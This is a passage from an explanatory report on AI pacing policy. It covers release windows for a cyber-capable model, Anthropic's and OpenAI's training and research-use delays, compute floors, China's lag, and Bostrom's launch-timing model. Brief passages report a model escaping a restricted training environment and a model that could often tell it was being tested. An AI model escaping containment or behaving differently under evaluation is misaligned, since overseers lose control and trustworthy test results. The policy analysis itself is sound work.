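| Fixed in the main results | The speed at which users install patches, the 48-round horizon, the damage per attack, the attacker's place one generation behind until the window closes |

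Landolt and colleagues chose the delay cost, *c* = 0.05, after trial runs with invented capabilities. In those runs, the best window fell between zero and the full horizon only within a certain band of costs, and they picked a value inside that band. Varying the cost for Mythos Preview matters because an intermediate window could otherwise have come from that choice. A pre-release of some length remained the best choice throughout the range they examined, though higher costs shortened it.

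In a separate check of the five abilities, testing patches and writing them had the largest effect on both attacks and welfare, while the attacker's skill at working backwards from a patch had the smallest. This fits Glasswing's experience, in which partners found flaws much faster than maintainers could check and patch them.

The published results give the share of draws in which another policy is better, but they don't show what those draws have in common, as scenario discovery would. The draws also use a single value for the loss from delay, so they barely cover cases that combine a small jump in capability with a large loss from delay, where a public release seems most likely to be the better policy.

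The random draws change the size of one jump in capability, but nothing in the game determines when the next jump comes, so none of the quantities in the table is a growth parameter in the usual sense. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks growth in hacking ability by the length of task that the best models complete 80 percent of the time. AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it doubled every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

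Over a window of 168 days, the length would grow by about 60 percent at the slower of those two rates and more than double at the faster one. In the game, the strongest model stays the same throughout, but Anthropic released a successor to Mythos Preview after 63 days, and AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview was stronger than the one it had tested first. With growth this fast, a lab might do better to give defenders each new model as it releases the one before. Defenders would then stay one model ahead of the public, and no model would need a window longer than the time between models.

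### If a rival catches up

In the game, attackers get the new abilities only when the lab releases its model. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs to future work, but the rough effect of competition follows from their formula.

Suppose a rival matches the model after τ rounds, as in the invented catch-up example. For any window longer than τ, the lab's payoff is

*u*(τ) − *cW*,

which falls by *c* with every extra round. If *W*\* is the best window without rivals, and the payoff rises up to that point and falls afterwards, the best window with a rival is the smaller of *W*\* and τ. A lab that planned for 24 weeks and met a rival after 10 would pay 0.7 for the last 14 weeks and protect nobody.

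The lab usually doesn't know τ in advance. Let *m*(*W*) be the protection that one more round of head start provides, and *S*(*W*) the probability that no rival has caught up by then. A lab that has to announce a fixed date should lengthen the window only while

*S*(*W*) × *m*(*W*) > *c*.

Without rivals, the lab would stop roughly when an extra round adds 0.05 of protection. If there is an even chance that a rival has caught up by then, the extra round is worth only 0.025 on average, and the lab should have stopped sooner. Faster growth among rivals lowers *S* and shortens the window further.

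A lab that can watch its rivals could instead adopt an adaptive policy with 24 weeks as the maximum, provided it reacts quickly.

How much this would have changed the advice to Anthropic depends on what counts as catching up. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of AISI's expert-level tasks on average, against 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview. It also became the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. According to The Decoder, AISI thinks that attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. On April 30, Willison (2026) noted that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos Preview, was already available to everyone. If Anthropic's lead ended then, it ended 23 days after the announcement, which is about how long the average defender in the game needs just to find a flaw.

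There are reasons to think the lead lasted longer. Many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before April 7. AISI's scores measure a model's capabilities, but OpenAI's safeguards may have kept the public from using all of them. In the same round of results, the later version of Mythos Preview completed the simulated company attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before. On June 2 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. That would be 34 to 60 weeks after the original announcement, by which time even a 24-week window would have ended.

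So the best window could be from about three weeks to the full 24, depending on which of these dates a planner accepts. That range is wider than the 9 to 15 weeks the random draws produced for Mythos Preview. Uncertainty about rivals matters more here than uncertainty about the panel's estimates, but the study tested only the uncertainty about the estimates.

### Other limits, and the researchers' defence

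Landolt and colleagues acknowledge most of the simplifications. They chose GPT-5.1 for the panel so that no model would assess itself, and they cite studies in which groups of language models came close to human forecasting accuracy. Their main argument is that the estimates determine the size of the protective gap, but not whether it protects. The random draws support this within the range the panel gave. The argument is weaker for the release date, which a different set of estimates can easily move by a month.

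The game is limited to three flaws because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with each one. This limit has a large effect, since going from one flaw to two doubles the recommended window, and Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws by May. The pattern can't sensibly be extended from two flaws to hundreds, partly because many organisations patch at the same time, while the game has a single defender who does one thing a week. The game also makes individual patches too slow. At the abilities estimated for Mythos Preview, the defender needs about seven weeks to go from finding a flaw to shipping a patch, while Glasswing's serious flaws took two weeks on average. These errors probably push the recommended window in opposite directions, but they would cancel out only by luck.

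Players in the game can also see exactly how far the other side has got. The researchers accept that this overstates the defender's strength, but argue that the case for a pre-release still holds because the protection comes from better capabilities, not better information. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Full observability could make the head start look more valuable than it is. A defender who can see which flaw the attacker is working on will use a head start very efficiently, while real maintainers, who have thousands of reports and don't know which flaws attackers will find first, will waste some of theirs.

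They defend their assumptions about the attacker's motives in a similar way. The attacker in the game cares only about damage and pays nothing for an attack, so the results are an upper limit on harm.

The game's figure for installing patches has an unacknowledged problem. It treats an industry average of 63 days as the time by which everyone has installed the patch. If coverage rises steadily over 63 days, the average user installs the patch after about 32 days. An average of 63 days would mean full coverage after 126. If the industry figure does measure installation, users are exposed for about twice as long as the game assumes, and all three release policies do more damage than it predicts.

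The researchers treat the conversion from rounds to calendar time as approximate and present the result as a strategy rather than a precise duration. They also note that a lab weighs what it would lose by delaying, so it may choose a shorter window than would be best for society. A company losing customers to a newly released rival has a reason to shorten the window.

The game differs most from Anthropic's actual decision in the policies it allows. In the game, the public gets the whole model or none of it. With Fable 5, Anthropic released most of the model's abilities and withheld the dangerous ones, and its early data showed that over 95 percent of sessions never triggered a block. In the game, this would greatly reduce *c*, the cost of each further week of withholding, and so lengthen the best window for the hacking skills that remain restricted. Landolt and colleagues list such safeguards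 as a possible extension. An extended game would need to include the probability that attackers get past the safeguards, because a working universal jailbreak would end the defenders' head start as soon as someone found it.

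## Delaying training or release: effects on capability and on rivals

A developer that wants more time can postpone training its next model, releasing a model it has already trained, or using that model in its own research. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was doing all three. Forecasters estimate that its six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Holding back a release may slow rivals more than delaying training does, but only rivals that learn from released models.

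### Three kinds of delay

| What the developer postpones | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Training | One training run | Research, experiments, and the use and release of existing models |
| Release | Public access | Use by staff, research with the model, training of its successor |
| Research use | Use of the new model to build stronger ones | Training, safety tests, even public release |

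A release delay on its own might speed up a developer's progress, because staff can keep working with the withheld model and run experiments on the chips that would have served the public. Postponing the model's use in the developer's own research avoids this problem, and the developer could do so for months while still releasing the model to the public on the first day.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a legal version of the research-use delay. Before using a new version of a model, a developer would file a short digital fingerprint of its weights with an auditor. For a fixed period, at first 10 days and perhaps later 90, staff could use that version only for safety tests. Training could continue in the meantime. annawang decided against blocking training as well, partly because developers would then have a reason to submit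 fewer versions for testing. The other reason was that researchers keep finding better methods while a run is on hold, and can apply them all at once when it starts.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI delayed

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the company's reasons. Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time, and wanted to better protect the model's weights before training began. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

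Scripps News reports the other two measures: Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that safeguards could keep up, and it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. The wait does not apply to work on safety, security and alignment. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

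UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic engineers had already left capability work for safety-related teams, and more than 100 other employees were following. The company will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. It still argues that the schedule changed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The disclosure is good evidence of a delay but little evidence of how far it set the company back. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a group of models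 and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway.

OpenAI had paused some of its training three months earlier. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the pause to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to early evidence that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. In this later stage of training, a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI then kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. It also stopped research jobs in which models could run code or use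 tools with internet access, and reviewed each one before letting it resume. Some of the slowdown will continue after the pause because the new monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed for the activity it covers.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the pause partly to "extremely rapid" progress, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused again in late September after a model escaped a restricted training environment.

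OpenAI's August pause worked like an adaptive policy, because a test result and an incident triggered it and new evidence was supposed to end it. Anthropic acted before any trigger and set a date. Neither approach ensures that a developer will know enough when the delay ends. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. They told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it.

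### The AI Futures Model

To estimate how a delay would affect later capabilities, a planner needs a model of how research increases capability. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has built one called the AI Futures Model. Its main inputs are the computing power available for training and experiments, the number of human researchers, and how much of their research work AI can take over.

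In this feedback loop, researchers run experiments and find more efficient ways to train models. They can then train a stronger model on the same chips, and that model takes over more of the research. At first AI mainly speeds up the coding of experiments. Later it also gets better at choosing which experiments to run. Scarce chips and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas both slow the loop.

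The result depends on numbers that nobody can measure well, including how capable a model must be to replace a company's programmers, how quickly AI's research judgement improves, and how fast new ideas get harder to find. Members of the group therefore enter their own estimates, and the group can run the same policy under each member's median values. The members disagree enough to matter, with median dates for the Automated Coder milestone ranging from 2027 to 2030. That milestone arrives when a company would rather lose all its human programmers than give up AI for coding.

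### Reserving compute or keeping new models out of research

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes several ways for the US government to slow development. One is a pair of compute floors, which would require each frontier company to use at least 70 percent of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for work on capabilities, including training, experiments and running AI researchers.

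With the publication requirement, auditors don't have to decide which research counts as safety work. A company that used the safety share to improve capabilities would be spending its own compute to help its competitors. Some of the work would still improve capabilities, so the modellers assume that the safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would. In their runs, the floors take effect once companies reach Automated Coder.

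The floors have loopholes. A company could pay a customer to generate training data and send it back, or could train on records of what its customers do. The group would ban both and put auditors inside the companies to check.

Another proposal would let companies use AI in AI research only if they had trained it at least nine months earlier. Auditors would have to judge which uses count as research, but companies could spend their compute as they liked. Companies would probably release models to the public before using them in research, which would reverse the usual order and give society more warning.

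The group ran the floors using two members' median parameters. It found that the nine-month rule allows faster progress than the floors at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones. It also expects the rule to have a larger effect if AI research accelerates quickly.

A much simpler calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a developer is 42 points below a dangerous level of capability and is gaining 14 points a year. Under steady growth, that pace stays the same. With mild feedback, it doubles for every 14 points gained by the models that researchers use, and with strong feedback, for every 7. Suppose also that the floors halve the pace of progress throughout, and that the nine-month rule makes researchers work with the models they had nine months before. Growth followed the same pattern before either policy began.

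| Growth model | Months to danger with no policy | With compute floors | With the nine-month rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 36 | 72 | 36 |
| Mild feedback | 15.1 | 30.3 | 26.7 |
| Strong feedback | 8.5 | 17.0 | 23.7 |

The floors stretch the time there would otherwise have been, so they add three years under steady growth but only 8.5 months under strong feedback. The nine-month rule delays the acceleration, so it adds nothing when there is no acceleration and about 15 months when feedback is strong. The floors give the longest delay in the first two rows, and the nine-month rule gives the longest in the last.

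The timing of the extra months also matters. With strong feedback, the developer takes under two months to cover the last 21 points with the floors and about six months with the nine-month rule. The AI Futures Project values extra months more when they come late, because the danger is greater by then and stronger AI systems can help with safety research.

People who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate research should have little objection to the nine-month rule, since they would expect it to change little. This makes the rule attractive under deep uncertainty, because people can accept it without agreeing on a forecast. The doubters would still have to check why growth looks steady, though. If AI's growing contribution is just making up for ideas that are getting harder to find, taking newer models away from researchers would slow progress even though nobody had seen any acceleration.

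Both proposals are much stricter than anything a company has adopted. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days, and Amodei wants a law that starts at 60 to 90 days. Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's projections for both in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Gould and Bostock (2026) used a separate run of the group's model to study when superintelligence would arrive in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

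| Wait before research use | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. He generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

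For the two later milestones, the delays are longer than the waits themselves because the wait recurs with each new model. A rough formula explains the pattern. Let *v* be the pace of progress with the newest model, in points a year, and *W* the wait in years. Researchers then work with a model that is about *vW* points weaker. If each point of capability adds *k* to the pace, they lose about *kvW* of it, which adds about *kW*/*v* years to the time needed for each point. Adding this up over the whole period gives

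delay ≈ *W* × ln *R*,

where *R* is the factor by which research speeds up. If research never speeds up, *R* is 1 and the delay is zero. For the 14-day wait, delays of 14, 28 and 37 days would correspond to research becoming about 2.7, 7 and 14 times as fast. The formula overstates the effect of long waits, because they weaken the acceleration that produces the delay. A 60-day wait is more than four times as long as a 14-day one, but it delays superintelligence by only 3.4 times as much.

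Gould and Bostock stress that these delays are short. Amodei argued in his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that capability growth had to slow so that safety work could keep up, and Gould and Bostock quote his hope that this might provide "an extra year or two". In the model, a 60-day wait gains about four months. Research continues at nearly the same pace because the newest AI model that staff may use is only slightly behind the one they may not use.

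Amodei would also like regulators to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Lifland prefers caps on the compute that companies use for research. In August, his group thought a limit on each company's assessed risk would be best if outside assessors could apply it well, but warned that companies would press those assessors to call their models safe. A cap on research's share of compute is cruder than a risk limit but much easier to audit.

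### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

Lifland projects that Anthropic's training delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the company is postponing only one training run, while its researchers keep using existing models to look for better training methods. When pretraining begins in January, it can use methods that didn't exist in November, and the resulting model should be stronger than the one originally planned. If all work at Anthropic stopped for six weeks, its later models would arrive about six weeks late.

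Two and a half days is about 6 percent of six weeks, so Anthropic's progress towards dangerous capabilities would continue at about 94 percent of its normal pace during the delay. Developers can also improve existing models through later stages of training, without new pretraining. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a third as long as the training delay, but it has a bigger effect if the company keeps doing it, because it applies to each new frontier model.

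OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a related proposal, common limits on perplexity, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts text. He acknowledged a similar weakness, that such limits would miss advances outside pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, judged the idea good but weaker than other ways of slowing development. They added that a company could game the measure, for example by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z.

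Anthropic calls its six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News reports that Amodei expects continuing research to make up some of the lost time, but by no means all of it. Anthropic's view may still be compatible with Lifland's estimate, because the next model could reach customers weeks late while later milestones hardly move. The projection also seems to cover only the training run, so the total effect should be larger if more than 100 people stop working on capabilities.

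Anthropic's main argument for delaying training is that a stolen copy of a model's weights can't be recalled, so it makes sense to secure the computers before the new weights exist. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters and has fixed more than 18,000 internal security flaws. Six extra weeks of such work are useful even if the delay barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive.

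But the delay does very little to restore a safety margin that has become too small. At 28 points a year, six weeks without growth would prevent a 3.2-point rise, while Lifland's figure of two and a half days would prevent a rise of about 0.2 points. A planner who modeled the six-week delay as six weeks without growth would overstate its benefit sixteenfold.

### What a release delay does to other labs

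A delay by one company helps its closest competitors first. 80,000 Hours argues that every week of delay gives rivals time to win customers, investors and researchers with a better model, so no company wants to slow down first even if all would prefer a general slowdown. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei has said that withholding Mythos from February to June probably lost Anthropic a significant part of its several-month lead.

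The debate about national policy is mostly about China. In December 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk published an analysis of what Chinese labs would do if American labs slowed down. It estimates that Chinese labs are 6 to 7 months behind the US frontier and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American progress.

Other estimates of the current lag are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months across dozens of tests, and quotes a range of six to nine months from David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser. The AI Futures Project estimates 4 to 8 months, and Amodei says that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's average of about seven months compares public release dates, but American companies often keep their best models in-house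 for months. ChinaTalk suggests adding about two months to account for this.

The estimate of 13 to 14 months has less evidence behind it. It draws on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Leading US labs have roughly 16 times as much computing power as their rivals, which IFP calculates from past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimates that distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, reduces that lead by about 6.5 months. It had few experiments to calibrate the distillation estimate on, and other estimates vary a good deal.

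A given lead in computing power also amounts to fewer months when progress is faster. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the example baseline in Anthropic's safety policy, labs need about 15 months to cover a 16-fold difference. If it grows 81-fold, they need 7.6 months. IFP's estimate of 13 months could therefore be reasonable for recent years but too high for the next few.

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting" to "distillation" for how Chinese labs follow American ones, after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Besides distilling American models, Chinese labs copy methods that American labs have shown to work and buy the same training data for less a few months later. If following American labs gives them about six months of progress, and American labs hold their models for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have nothing new to learn from during that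 time, and the balance between the two might hardly change.

On the newsletter's own estimates, this argument holds for delays of up to about seven months. Suppose Chinese labs need public access to American models for all of their drafting, and currently match a model 6.5 months after its release. If American labs hold every model for three more months, Chinese labs match it three months later too, so the gap between the best public models on each side stays at 6.5 months. But Chinese labs could reach the same level by themselves about 13.5 months after the original release date, so delaying beyond seven months doesn't slow them further. Each additional month of delay then narrows the public gap by a month, until it closes at 13.5 months.

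The delay could also limit misuse. Most Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, so slowing these companies postpones the day when anyone can download a dangerous capability. In this calculation, a six-month American delay would postpone that day by six months.

The result is much less favourable if Chinese labs also learn in other ways. Researchers read one another's papers and blog posts, ideas spread through conversation, and spies may steal methods or weights. Suppose only half of the drafting depends on public models. A six-month delay would then slow Chinese labs by three months, and the gap between public models would shrink from 6.5 months to 3.5.

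The argument also holds only if all the leading American labs wait. A Chinese lab that couldn't use Claude Mythos Preview, for example, could soon study OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was public and comparable at hacking. ChinaTalk's analysis therefore supports a rule for all the labs better than a delay by one company.

Better defences against copying would also weaken the case for delaying release, because a delay would then prevent less copying. American labs now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have reduced the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI reports that its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. ChinaTalk doubts that these measures will be enough. Chinese buyers can get access through overseas resellers, and a model's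 actions remain visible when it edits files or runs tests on a customer's computer. A lab can train on those actions and check the resulting code automatically. Chinese labs appear to have learned the most in coding, the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

### Slowing American research itself

Because limits on research slow the leader directly, they would shrink the United States' lead more than release delays would. ChinaTalk expects American labs to lose some of their lead but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a lab that gives up a large share of its compute falls behind by less than that share suggests.

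However, the remaining lead depends heavily on the size of the cut. If a 16-fold advantage in compute gives a 13-month lead, halving American research compute leaves an eightfold advantage and a lead of nearly 10 months. Cutting it by 90 percent leaves a 1.6-fold advantage and a lead of about 2 months. The compute floors would leave capability research with the equivalent of a tenth of a company's total compute. The actual loss would be smaller than this suggests, because American labs already use much of their compute to serve customers, and Chinese labs have customers too. Still, a deep cut might make a plan unsafe even if a moderate one would not.

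The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese labs would take about a year to catch up if American labs stopped completely. It puts the American lead at 4 to 8 months, which implies that Chinese labs would progress at between a third and two thirds of the current American pace without new American advances to follow. It adds that the US could speed up again if China was about to take the lead. It also thinks that faster American progress would partly benefit China as long as a foreign government could steal American companies' best models, so a slower pace combined with much better security might even increase the American lead.

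Sacks makes the opposing case that, with a lead of only six to nine months, "every month counts". Amodei partly shares this concern. In a passage Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he argues that democracies can't slow down by more than their lead without letting projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead. He therefore wants to lengthen the lead with export controls on chips and measures against distillation.

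The objection is serious because published estimates of the lead vary widely and the consequences of being wrong could be severe. If the true lead is four months and Chinese labs depend on American models less than IFP thinks, a slowdown that looks safe at the central estimates could lose the lead. The US also can't count on China slowing down voluntarily. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping described Amodei's first essay as a "Cold War playbook", and that Trump rejected a slowdown as well. Amodei does mention one piece of progress since then, a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

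Qian, a researcher at GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian concludes that the worry about slowing down is partly psychological, and that no lead may ever seem large enough. A condition such as "once we are further ahead" needs a number to work as a signpost. For example, a government could commit to slowing development while the measured lead is above six months and speeding up again when it falls below four.

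Lifland rejects fitting a slowdown inside the lead because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years, longer than any lead could provide. His group would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, it would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

### When the policy changes the growth rate

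The worked example with four release policies assumed that rivals would gain between 0.5 and 4 points a month whatever the lab did. If rivals learn from the lab's public models, that assumption can lead to the wrong choice. When rivals gain 2 points a month, the 6-month hold has a loss of 33 and the 3-month hold has a loss of 15. But suppose half of the rivals' progress comes from studying the model once it is public. While the lab withholds it, they gain only 1 point a month and need six months to catch up instead of three. The 6-month hold's loss then falls to 12, making that hold the better choice.

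The longer hold is better if at least 44 percent of the rivals' progress depends on the lab's release. The AI Futures Project's estimate for a complete American halt suggests that one to two thirds of Chinese labs' progress depends on American research as a whole. They must depend less on any one company's model, and other American labs probably depend on it even less than they do. A lab acting alone should usually keep the shorter hold, while a government that could make every lab wait might reasonably choose the longer one.

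The growth trends that planners use also reflect past policies. Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year comes from a period when companies mostly released models soon after training them and could use them in research immediately. Using it as a forecast assumes that both practices continue. The economist Robert Lucas criticized economic models on these grounds in 1976, arguing that statistical relationships observed under one policy may not hold under another.

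Planners can avoid the mistake by varying the causes of growth instead of the growth rate. For a release decision, they would vary the strength of the feedback from AI research, the pace rivals could manage unaided, and the share of rivals' progress that depends on released models. They would then calculate a separate growth rate for each policy in each scenario. The comparison between compute floors and the nine-month rule uses this method. Trying several growth rates with a fixed delay for each policy would have hidden the change in ranking. However, the causes of growth are harder to measure than a trend on an index.

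Adaptive policies also become harder to design. Suppose a government orders labs to wait nine months before using new models in research, and promises to lift the rule when growth falls below 14 points a year. If growth falls, the rule may have worked, or growth may have been about to slow anyway. Lifting the rule is safe if growth was already going to slow, but could restart the acceleration if the rule was what stopped it.

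## Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks how long people alive today should want to wait before someone launches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He considers delays of years or decades, whereas company delays last weeks or months. He calculates the best launch date for different combinations of assumptions about the danger and the pace of safety research. In 40 of the 49 combinations in the basic version of the model, the best wait is under ten years. The answer depends heavily on how fast safety research lowers the risk, which nobody knows, and on the decision to count only people who already exist.

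### Launch now or never

Bostrom assumes that the average person has about 40 years left. After a successful launch, better medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. Life expectancy would then be roughly 1,400 years.

Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching now gives an expected 1,400(1 − *x*) years, and never launching gives 40. Launching is better when

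1,400(1 − *x*) > 40,

so *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33 percent.

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. But when a reader objected to the 97 percent figure, he replied that it would be misleading to call such a risk acceptable. The calculation shows only that average life expectancy goes up, and does not account for people's dislike of large gambles.

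### Adding time

Waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. The timing model has four inputs:

- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40 or 0.025.
- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007.
- *p*₀ is the probability of catastrophe if the launch happens today.
- *g* is the share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year.

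Setting *r* = −ln(1 − *g*) turns the yearly rate into a continuous one, so the risk after *t* years is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). Waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk *p* has fallen far enough that

*rp* = *m*₀(1 − *p*) − *m*₁.

The left side is the risk that safety work removes by waiting slightly longer. The right side is roughly the chance of dying during that wait and so missing a successful launch. Solving for *p* gives the risk at which to launch, and from that the best wait:

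*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), *t*\* = (1/*r*) ln(*p*₀/*p*\*).

If *p*₀ is already below *p*\*, the best choice is to launch at once.

If the initial risk is 20 percent and safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, then *r* is 0.1054 and *p*\* is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6 percent. The risk falls from 20 to 18.6 percent in 0.67 years, so the best wait is about eight months.

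Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, because fast work is soon done and very slow work achieves too little to justify waiting. With an initial risk of 50 percent, the formula gives an immediate launch if safety work removes less than about 2.3 percent of the risk a year. At 1 percent a year, for example, the first year of waiting removes half a percentage point of risk, while the average person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying in that year. The best wait is longest, at 9.6 years, when the rate is about 7.6 percent, and falls to 3.9 years at 50 percent and 1.7 years at 90 percent.

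### If the planner does not know the rate

Each cell of the grid gives the best wait for someone who already knows that the cell's values are correct. The grid therefore shows how much the best wait depends on those values, but not how long to wait when the rate is unknown. Counting the cells that favor a given wait doesn't help, because the count depends on which rates Bostrom chose to include.

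A planner can instead use the same formulas to compare a few possible waits at several rates. The table shows life expectancy in years when the initial risk is 50 percent.

| Policy | Safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Wait 3.9 years | 663 | 853 | 1,231 |
| Wait 9.4 years | 612 | 910 | 1,114 |

In every column, the middle wait is within 57 years of the best result. The longer wait falls short by up to 117 years and launching now by up to 531, so minimax regret favours the middle wait. A planner who assigns probabilities to the rates would probably choose it too. Even if the planner rules out the 50 percent rate, launching now beats the middle wait only if the 1 percent rate has a probability above about 80 percent.

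Using the average rate as a best guess would lead to waiting too long. If the three rates are equally likely, the best fixed wait is 4.5 years, but putting their average, about 20 percent, into the formula gives 7.2 years. After five years, waiting longer helps much only if the true rate is 10 percent, because at the fastest rate nearly all the risk has already gone, and at the slowest rate more waiting would do little to reduce it.

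An adaptive planner could wait a year, measure progress in safety research and then decide. If the rate turned out to be 1 percent, waiting that year would have reduced life expectancy by about 9 years, which is small compared with the possible gains. But that signpost of failing safety research would then trigger an immediate launch, with a risk of nearly 50 percent. In a company safety framework, the same finding would be a reason to stop. The arithmetic is right, so anyone who rejects this result has to disagree with what the model includes or leaves out.

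### Discounting, quality of life and caution

Bostrom adds three adjustments in turn. The first discounts future years of life by 3 percent a year. The second assumes life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. The third uses estimates from health economics to give extra years diminishing value, so doubling someone's total of discounted, quality-adjusted years raises its value by only about 67 percent. The LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these optimal waiting times for an initial risk of 50 percent.

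| Version of the model | No safety progress | 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | Launch now | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| With 3% discounting | Never launch | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Also with better life after launch | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| Also with diminishing value | Launch now | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years | 1.6 years |

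These value judgements hardly matter if safety work removes at least half the risk each year, but if it removes 1 percent a year, they change the model's answer from launching today to waiting 29 years.

Discounting also overturns the finding that very slow safety progress favours an early launch, at least when the initial risk is 50 percent. A 3 percent discount rate makes the far future count for much less, which lowers the break-even risk for launching now or never from 97 to 44 percent. The initial risk is then too high to accept, so slower progress means a longer wait, and no progress means no launch. A planner therefore has to check whether the initial risk is above the break-even level before drawing any conclusion from slow progress.

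### Reaching the capability quickly, then pausing

A constant rate of safety progress is unrealistic, because researchers can learn more once they have the system to study. Bostrom therefore divides the time before launch into two stages. The first lasts until someone can deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the second is a deliberate pause before full deployment.

Bostrom assumes that safety work removes risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause and 25 percent for the next year. The rate is then 5 or 10 percent for five years, and 2 percent after that. The length of the first stage, before the pause, is the closest the paper comes to a parameter for capability growth, and Bostrom tries values of 0, 5, 10 and 20 years. The table shows the best pause length when safety work removes 5 percent of the risk a year during both the first stage and the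 five-year period of the pause.

| Years until AGI | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
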